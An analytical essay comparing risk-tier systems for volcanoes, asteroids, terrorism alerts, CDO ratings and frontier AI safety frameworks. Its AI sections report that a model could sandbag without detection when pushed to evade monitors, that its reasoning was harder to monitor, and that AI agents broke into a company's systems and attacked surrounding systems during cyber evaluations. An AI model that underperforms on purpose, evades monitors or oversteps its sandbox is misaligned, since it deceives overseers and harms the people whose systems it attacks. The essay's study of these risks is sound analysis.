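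These figures don't prove that observatories are too cautious. About four in five of the eruptions were small, and small eruptions can come with few or no warning signs. False alarms were common too. A third of all alerts came during unrest that led to no eruption, and that share rises to nearly 60% when alerts issued after an eruption had started are excluded. Frequent misses and frequent false alarms together suggest that the evidence was weak, whatever the threshold. Winson and colleagues count the alerts without eruptions as appropriate because the unrest was real, but people who had left their homes might not consider them appropriate.

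Papale (2017) wants scientists to publish probabilities instead of setting levels, and to let officials define the levels and their thresholds. He argues that volcanoes don't change in steps, so the boundaries between levels make sense only as triggers for action, and a scientist who changes the level is making a decision for society. Fearnley and Beaven dispute this argument.

The cost-loss rule shows what officials would have to decide. Suppose evacuating a town costs $20 million, and an eruption would do $2 billion of harm if everyone were still at home. Under the rule, officials should evacuate when the chance of an eruption exceeds 1%. Volcanologists can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to put a price on the lives included in the $2 billion, or to say who should pay the $20 million.

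Officials, however, want a level from the scientists. Their agencies are busy, and they use the level to judge how urgent the situation is and how many staff they need. One user in the Cascades, frustrated by long debates over the wording of a statement, told the researchers that "we just need to know that something has changed". Officials may also have little time to act. According to *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano*, a successful evacuation on the Caribbean island of St Vincent required 24 to 48 hours' notice of any increased likelihood of an explosive eruption.

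Scientists have also found that simple levels work better in a crisis. In December 1989, a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, in Alaska, and the crew restarted them only 1 km above nearby peaks. The head of the Alaska observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. Colleagues expanded it into a six-by-six matrix, but the observatory went back to the four colours. Aviation authorities later adopted the code internationally.

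Fearnley and Beaven doubt that scientists can confine themselves to science when they advise officials, and recommend that the two groups talk regularly instead. Their evidence comes from a single US agency with a duty to serve the public, while Papale works at an institute devoted mainly to research. They acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Papale accepts levels that officials define, and officials could agree in advance on a forecast directive that converts the scientists' probability into a level within minutes. Everyone would then know who had chosen the threshold. But in the example above, the scientists would know that reporting 1.1% instead of 0.9% would cause the town to be evacuated, so they would still have a reason to bias the forecast. A single volcano usually erupts too rarely for anyone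 to check such small probabilities against its record. Papale also concedes that most observatories have no experts in statistics.

### An asteroid and a published rule

The Torino scale rates the danger from an asteroid from 0 to 10. The rating combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do, according to WOKV. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's impact risk increases to 3.1%, highest ever recorded*. Level 4 means the same chance of regional devastation.

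A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Slides from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) show that it reached level 1 two days later and level 3 on 27 January, when the chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1%. The later figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and CBS News.

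| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% | 1 |
| 27 January | 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| After the all-clear of 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The 3.1% was the highest chance NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. A rise followed by a sudden drop is normal for an asteroid that will miss. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line 100 Earth-widths long, and Earth covers one of those widths. The chance of impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations will probably show that Earth is off the line, and the chance will drop to zero.

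The collapse therefore doesn't show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss. IAWN estimates that an asteroid of this size with a 1% chance of impact should turn up about once in 50 years, because asteroids of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years.

The level for 2024 YR4 stayed at 3 while the chance of a collision tripled and then halved. For an object of its size, the level would still have been 3 at a 50% chance, because the next level that applies is for a certain collision. The level also depends on size. The asteroid Apophis reached level 4 in 2004 with a chance of between 1.6% and 2.7%, IFLScience reports, because it is larger than 2024 YR4.

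Even with a published rule, scientists still have to estimate an asteroid's size. Early estimates for 2024 YR4 ranged from 40 to 90 metres. According to heise online's *Impact risk just over 3 percent*, an impact would do local damage at the lower end of that range and have at least regional effects at the upper end. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate to about 60 metres, according to IAWN, but only on 26 March, after the danger of a 2032 impact had passed.

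Scientists also decide when to speak and what to emphasise. NASA and the European Space Agency met to assess the asteroid on 21 January, before the chance of impact reached 1%. The network issued its official notification on 29 January. CNEOS's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 reaches level 3 on the Torino Scale* (2025), a statement from the NASA centre that calculates impact risks, said that a chance of just over 1% meant an almost 99% chance of a miss.

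However, an analyst would have found it hard to change 0.9% to 1% unnoticed. NASA's centre, a European Space Agency centre and an Italian group each calculated the orbit independently, so the others would probably have questioned the difference. Analysts also had little reason to try, because level 3 mainly led astronomers to make more observations. If a level obliged governments to pay for a mission to deflect the asteroid, they might argue much harder over its size and orbit.

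Volcanologists can't simply copy this arrangement, because a published rule is most useful when independent teams can reproduce the estimate it uses. Astronomers can calculate an orbit from well-understood physics and a growing set of observations, but nobody can directly observe most of what happens beneath a volcano.

### A threat level that rarely came down

The US government introduced its colour-coded terrorism warnings, the Homeland Security Advisory System, on 11 March 2002. According to Deseret News, green meant a low risk of attack, blue a general risk, yellow a significant risk, orange a high risk and red a severe risk. The Department of Homeland Security (2009) said the warnings were meant to prompt protective measures that would make an attack less likely or less harmful.

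The government changed the level 17 times between 2002 and 2006, but never to blue or green, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. The last changes followed the discovery in 2006 of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

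Officials had little to gain by lowering the threat level. If they lowered it from yellow to blue and an attack followed, everyone would blame them. Keeping it at yellow spread the burden among many people, and nobody could prove that the caution was unnecessary. Suppose an official expects 1,000 times as much blame for lowering the level just before an attack as for keeping it up through another quiet month. Lowering it then benefits the official only if the chance of an attack that month is below about 0.1%.

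The colours also didn't stand for a stated probability of a defined event, so nobody could show that the chance had fallen below the threshold for yellow. The danger may have justified yellow throughout, but the public had no way to check. People also learned little from a level that didn't change. One emergency manager interviewed for the volcano research said that people had stopped paying attention to the terrorism alerts because the level stayed the same for years. Hawaii has a similar problem with Kilauea, which erupted so continuously that orange became its normal alert level.

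Schneier makes a different criticism in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, that the terrorism colours left the public to worry or buy duct tape, whereas the US military's DEFCON levels tell units exactly what to do when the level changes. The colour system was more useful to organisations with plans. According to Security Debrief's summary of a 2009 government task force report, the system's main success was in detailed planning of the protective measures to take when the threat rose.

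The task force recognised that the department found it institutionally difficult to lower a level. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* quotes it as saying, "The escalators need to run both ways." The task force proposed making blue the normal state and returning to it within 15 days of any increase, unless credible intelligence justified keeping the level up.

With an expiry date, the level falls unless someone gives a reason to keep it up, so officials no longer need the courage to lower it. They could still renew it every 15 days out of habit, so the requirement for fresh evidence matters as much as the deadline. An expiry date suits an alert based on a tip about a planned attack, because the tip goes out of date. But an erupting volcano may be just as dangerous on the sixteenth day, so an alert there should end when the observations change.

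In 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. According to the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, the government now issues detailed alerts when it has information about a specific or credible threat, and labels each threat "imminent" or "elevated". It therefore no longer needs to set a national colour on days when it has nothing specific to report.

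### Credit ratings

In the terrorism system, officials could avoid blame by keeping the level high. A credit rating agency can have a financial reason to rate a security favourably, because the company selling it usually pays for the rating and can hire another agency instead. An AI developer that assesses its own models has a similar conflict of interest.

The conflict was particularly strong for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. The top tranche has the first claim on the income, so it can be much safer than the pool as a whole and earn the highest rating, AAA. Investors accept a lower return on AAA debt, so the seller wants that tranche to be as large as possible.

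Suppose an agency's model supports a AAA rating for 70% of a $500 million CDO, or $350 million. If the agency allows 76%, another $30 million gets that rating. If investors accept one percentage point less interest on that $30 million, the seller saves $300,000 a year, and the investors take more risk than the rating indicates.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by a leading agency. The agency frequently made favourable adjustments beyond its main model, which enlarged the AAA tranches. The adjustments were larger when the model had given a CDO a smaller AAA share, and the likely legitimate reasons did not explain them well. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

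The agencies have a reasonable case for using judgement. The models were prone to error, and an analyst may know something about a CDO's manager or contracts that the model leaves out. If the model sometimes sets the AAA share too low, the smallest shares will include many of those errors, so a careful analyst would tend to raise them. Housing loans were also behind most downgrades of complex securities in 2007 and 2008, so many securities failed together for reasons that had little to do with individual adjustments.

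But if the adjustments had corrected the model's mistakes, the CDOs with the largest adjustments should not have done worse than the others. The later downgrades count against this defence, although they can't show whether analysts knowingly favoured customers or were too optimistic.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to isolating the incentive by comparing two departments within a single agency, one that issued ratings and one that monitored them afterwards. Both used the same model but had different financial incentives, and the ratings department made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the underlying assets, delays between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs that received more favourable assumptions from the ratings department were more likely to be downgraded later.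 If the ratings department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.

This is good evidence for giving the assessment to people who don't depend on the customer's business. They don't have to work for a different organisation, since the monitoring department belonged to the same agency, but they must be able to change the rating before investors rely on it. An outside firm would not solve the problem if the seller chose it, paid it and could drop it after an unwelcome result.

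Legal liability is another possible remedy. According to Zhou and Kumar (2012), the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, called for tighter regulation and more disclosure, and proposed to hold agencies liable for erroneous ratings. Liability gives an agency a reason to resist a customer who wants a better rating. But if courts punish only ratings that prove too high, an agency can protect itself by rating everything too low, and sound borrowers will pay more for their loans.

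## How do AI developers and regulators assign risk tiers today?

AI developers mostly assign risk tiers to their own models, based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. For example, a tier may depend on whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. An ability defined this way is called a capability threshold, and a model that meets it requires stricter safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that most companies' policies use such thresholds. Eight of the policies state conditions for halting development plans.

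A capability threshold covers only one part of the risk. For a model to contribute to a biological attack, someone must want to carry one out, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and succeed in the laboratory. A forecaster would estimate the chance of each step and combine the estimates. Developers instead judge whether the capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, which leaves the probability of harm implicit.

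### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
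| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

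A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

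OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the danger of a model rated High in biology as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks, but gives no figure for either. OpenAI can release the model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the framework doesn't quantify either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework commits the company to very little, because the sections on safeguards say little about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

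OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset scores, called indicative thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company may commission laboratory studies or bring in experts to attack the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI wants tests with high "precision" and "recall". In weather-warning terms, precision is one minus the false alarm ratio, and recall is the probability of detection. Weather agencies can calculate both from thousands of past warnings. OpenAI can't do this for its biology threshold, because nobody will let novices try to make a weapon to check whether the test was right.

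### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The policy has a table of capability thresholds and the measures required at each one. In chemistry and biology, one threshold covers help with known weapons and a higher one covers help with novel weapons. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. When a model crosses a threshold, readers therefore have to check which of the listed measures Anthropic has promised to take alone.

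The earlier May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied thresholds more directly to fixed packages of safeguards, called ASL standards. The company could release a model with the lower package, ASL-2, only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to apply ASL-3.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. OpenAI uses "critical" only for the higher of its two thresholds. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

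Before Google DeepMind can release a model widely, an internal body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

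### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies to only a few providers. *EU's general purpose AI code*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that these companies must assess each "systemic" risk against predetermined tiers before they release a model.

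The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires risk tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, though companies may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words, for example by using a risk matrix with a cell labelled "unlikely".

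For each risk tier their models have not yet reached, the code requires developers to estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds it, and to explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts shared with other companies. This is close to an ordinary probability forecast, with an event and a date that others could check. But the company making the forecast usually also decides whether its model has reached the tier, so a company that had predicted 2028 could make its forecast look right by delaying that decision until then.

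OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its public summary for the EU code and a Californian law. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control over a model. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and biological weapons largely repeat the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the threshold for severe harm is far lower than in that framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The two documents therefore use almost the same capability descriptions for harms of very different sizes.

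According to the summary, OpenAI estimates the probability of harm for these three risks, but the summary doesn't include those estimates. It also gives no date for reaching the next tier, although the fuller version for regulators may include one.

### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology in July 2025, and the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

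OpenAI says some capability tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a model that does well on them has not necessarily reached the threshold. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them perfectly may still fail to help in a real laboratory.

Failing a test can be much stronger evidence about a model's capability than passing it. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is over a capability threshold. Models over the threshold pass a test 95% of the time, and models below it pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 37%, so the developer can't rule the capability out, but the model is still probably below the threshold.

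A failed test is less reassuring if a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If one in five models over the threshold did this undetected, a failed test would leave a 9% chance that the model was over the threshold, instead of 2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This weakens the case for relying on a low score, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags in ordinary tests. The Preparedness Framework tells evaluators to use a cautious upper estimate if they can't overcome the problem of sandbagging.

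Test results can also go out of date. OpenAI treats them as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find tools or methods that draw out more.

### What probability does "cannot rule out" imply?

Taken literally, the phrase would set the threshold at a probability of zero. Nobody can be completely certain about a capable model, so almost every model would be in the top tier. Developers must therefore have some higher probability in mind, even if they have never written it down.

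The cost-loss rule suggests how to find it. Let p be the chance that a model is over the threshold, and h the chance that such a model, released without extra safeguards, would lead to a severe harm costing L. If safeguards cost C and would prevent the harm completely, they are worthwhile on average when

phL > C, that is, when p > C/(hL).

Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, the harm would cost $200 billion, and h is 1%. The developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 5%. If h is 0.1%, the threshold rises to 50%. A model with a 20% chance of having crossed would need safeguards in the first case but not in the second, even with identical test results. If safeguards prevented only half the harm, either threshold would double.

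These figures are invented, but they show why precaution may become easier over time. OpenAI notes that it can reuse many safeguards in later releases. If it had already built them and could extend them to another model for $10 million, the 5% threshold would fall to 0.5%. It would then make sense to treat a model as High even if it was unlikely to be. The first model near Critical is different, because the company has to build new safeguards and may have to stop work while building them.

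The right threshold also depends on what other developers do. If attackers could get the same help from an unprotected rival model, extra safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in this situation, but only if it rigorously confirms that the rival model exists and that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

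Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" also implies a probability. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 policy, stresses that the company had to make a positive case that a model was below the threshold. Like "cannot rule out", this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards. Neither phrase specifies how much doubt is acceptable, so two evaluators who both see a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold could put it in different tiers.

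### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI took less than a month to make its most consequential decision near a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

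On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI took these measures partly because of Astra's possible rating and partly in response to a July incident in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

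OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen test material during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. On that version, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

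This is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but it doesn't clearly meet every part of the Critical threshold. The definition requires attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems and on flaws of "all severity levels". The published examples involve browser software and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that these were not yet "many" systems to avoid the Critical label, so it seems to have read this part of its definition cautiously.

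OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

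Those figures compare two models, but the framework specifies no refusal rate that a Critical model must reach. A model that refuses 91.5% of requests still fails to refuse about one in 12, and whether the other layers of protection would stop those attempts matters more than the comparison with Sol. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which directly affects one of those layers.

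OpenAI's handling of the halt rule is also open to question. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After 7 August, OpenAI continued work that met the new controls and kept the rest paused. One could argue that the new controls were the missing standard, or that the halt did not apply until the formal designation. But OpenAI had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule that level out. When it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it imposed strict controls without a complete halt.

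A rule for Astra's monitoring is much clearer. If an automated system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't conclusively dismiss it within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it sets a deadline and a specific action to take if doubt remains.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and a verdict of "below"

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and below the threshold for novel ones. Uncertainty about the second threshold matters more, because help with a novel weapon could do much more harm than help with a known one. A model rated "below" that threshold could have a 2% chance of having crossed it or a 20% chance.

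Under OpenAI's precautionary rule, an evaluator would have to rule out the higher capability, not just show that it was unlikely, before calling a model "below" the threshold. An evaluator who chose the most probable tier would call the model "below" at a 20% chance of the higher capability, and even at 49%. Two companies can therefore publish similar thresholds and test results but reach different verdicts because they handle uncertainty differently.

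### Sound caution or convenient vagueness?

The precautionary High ratings look mainly like sound caution. OpenAI accepted extra safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary. If it had waited, that proof might have come only from an attack. The cost-loss calculation supports acting early even when the capability is fairly unlikely, if the harm would be large enough and the safeguards are not too burdensome.

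Still, the vagueness is useful to developers. If a company never states its probability, it can add safeguards at a 10% chance this year and accept the same chance next year, and nobody outside can show that its standard has changed. Outsiders also learn less from "High" when it covers both models that have crossed the threshold and models that might have.

Developers have reason to prefer the lower tier because a higher one can delay a release, use up computing power and block legitimate customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These drawbacks are worse if competitors do not take the same precautions.

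But a developer can also benefit from assigning a higher tier. Doing so protects it from the accusation that it ignored the danger, and the Hugging Face incident had made that accusation especially damaging by August. A "Critical" rating also signals to customers and investors that a model is exceptionally capable. A company that wants tighter rules for the industry can cite its own rating as evidence that they are needed. We therefore can't infer a developer's motive simply from whether it chose a higher or lower tier.

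The pause in Astra's training makes the announcement hard to dismiss as publicity. The quick release is less informative, because the company could have either prepared good safeguards or been unwilling to wait. These explanations are hard to tell apart because there is no standard for Critical safeguards.

### Rewriting the thresholds

OpenAI's December 2023 *Preparedness Framework* rated each model's risk before and after safeguards, on four levels from Low to Critical. The April 2025 revision removed Low and Medium and redefined High and Critical as capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that each remaining level now came with specific operational commitments.

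Removing the Low and Medium levels made sense for deciding which safeguards to apply, since those levels had little practical effect. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post, argues that they helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was. Without them, a model's public rating doesn't change until it reaches High. Google DeepMind did the opposite in 2026 when it added its tracked levels.

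OpenAI also changed which risks it tracked. It removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the problem needed wider social solutions and did not meet its definition of severe harm. It made nuclear and radiological risks a research category, partly because the relevant information is classified. The EU code later brought manipulation back into consideration, but OpenAI's summary for the code has no tiers for manipulation and describes the company's approach as exploratory.

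The timing of the revision may raise suspicion, because OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology by June 2025, two months later. However, ChatGPT agent still received that rating in July, and the revision added a requirement to consider misaligned models as well as malicious users. Some rewriting is also reasonable when a model comes near a vague threshold, because that is when developers learn most about it.

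Anthropic gives this as a reason for its own changes. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* says two years of experience had revealed growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and AI Productivity quotes Anthropic as calling the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Version 3 of the policy added regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The threshold for AI research refers to AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear, and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

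Clarifying a threshold makes it easier to enforce but can also change which side a model falls on. The Storm Prediction Center published its old and new tornado tables together in 2026, so anyone could see which forecasts changed level. AI developers could similarly rate their current models under both the old and new thresholds. A revision would raise fewer doubts if it moved no current or forthcoming model across the threshold.

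OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and its announcement about Astra two weeks later mentions no new version. The revision will therefore arrive after the first decision it was supposed to guide. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the planned rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI's stated reason was that the framework needed to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release.

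### Beyond the top tier

Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so a more dangerous successor would get the same rating as Astra. In the company's summary for the EU, Astra's capabilities also match the description of the top cyber tier. Since the code calls for at least one tier that a model has not reached, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier.

OpenAI has started to rely on other evidence. In late September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those for aviation or nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI had not yet reached. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public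 release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A Critical label alone would not have helped with that decision. OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is based on the logarithmic score, which, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule.

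A limit on perplexity would be a number, so evaluators would not have to argue over words such as "many". But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and someone would still have to estimate how likely a model with a given perplexity is to cause harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. A developer close to a limit could stay within it by choosing the text used for the measurement.

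## Could AI risk tiers be based on probability forecasts?

A risk threshold sets the acceptable probability and size of harm, so it deals with harm directly, unlike a limit on perplexity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. UK nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

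AI developers' policies contain few such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at 10% for how well it states its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which point to a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

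Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these concern the harm itself. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases, so they recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from what an AI system can do to the harm it might cause, and look for the capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators test for it.

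Suppose a regulator lets a model add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a large epidemic. Analysts estimate that a model adds 0.02 points for each extra 1% of novices it enables to complete some dangerous laboratory work. The capability threshold should then be an extra 5% of novices. Evaluators can test for that in a trial, but they can't observe a 0.1-point change in the chance of an epidemic.

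Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to look at its results and then decide the risk is acceptable. It also lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, by measuring both in expected deaths or dollars. But Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If a risk estimate implied that a capability threshold was too lax, a company could still keep the threshold if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

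The limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If AI regulators set separate limits and nobody added up the risks, a developer could divide biological attacks into many scenarios, each under its limit. The 9-9-9 rain forecast for Sydney led to no warning for the same reason.

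For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk rather than the total. But they find it unclear what baseline the increase should be measured from, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different ones. Suppose the annual risk is 0.3% without AI, 0.7% with rival models already on the market, and 0.8% after a new release. The new model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with having no AI, but only 0.1 compared with the risk just before its release. If every developer uses the risk just before release as its baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total keeps rising.

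### Tiers defined by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", with safeguards attached to each. The proposal came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

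In their example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one could both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second could both be unacceptable. If a single limit on expected harm separates the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones, the serious harm must be more than 17 times as bad as the insignificant one (0.85/0.05) and less than 95 times as bad (0.95/0.01). Anyone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would have to reject the 1% chance too. An expected-harm tier therefore requires an explicit judgement about how much worse one harm is than another, which designers can avoid making if they use a matrix with verbal labels.

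A one-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths also has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths. Many regulators don't treat the two as equivalent and set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

Under this proposal, safeguards can move a system into a lower tier. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", in which a developer chooses the safeguards that reduce risk at the lowest cost and an outside auditor checks the result. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier. This gives developers less room to manipulate the risk calculation, and Caputo and colleagues think it may be better while the effects of safeguards are hard to measure. If attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, a very capable system might belong in the unacceptable tier whatever the developer does.

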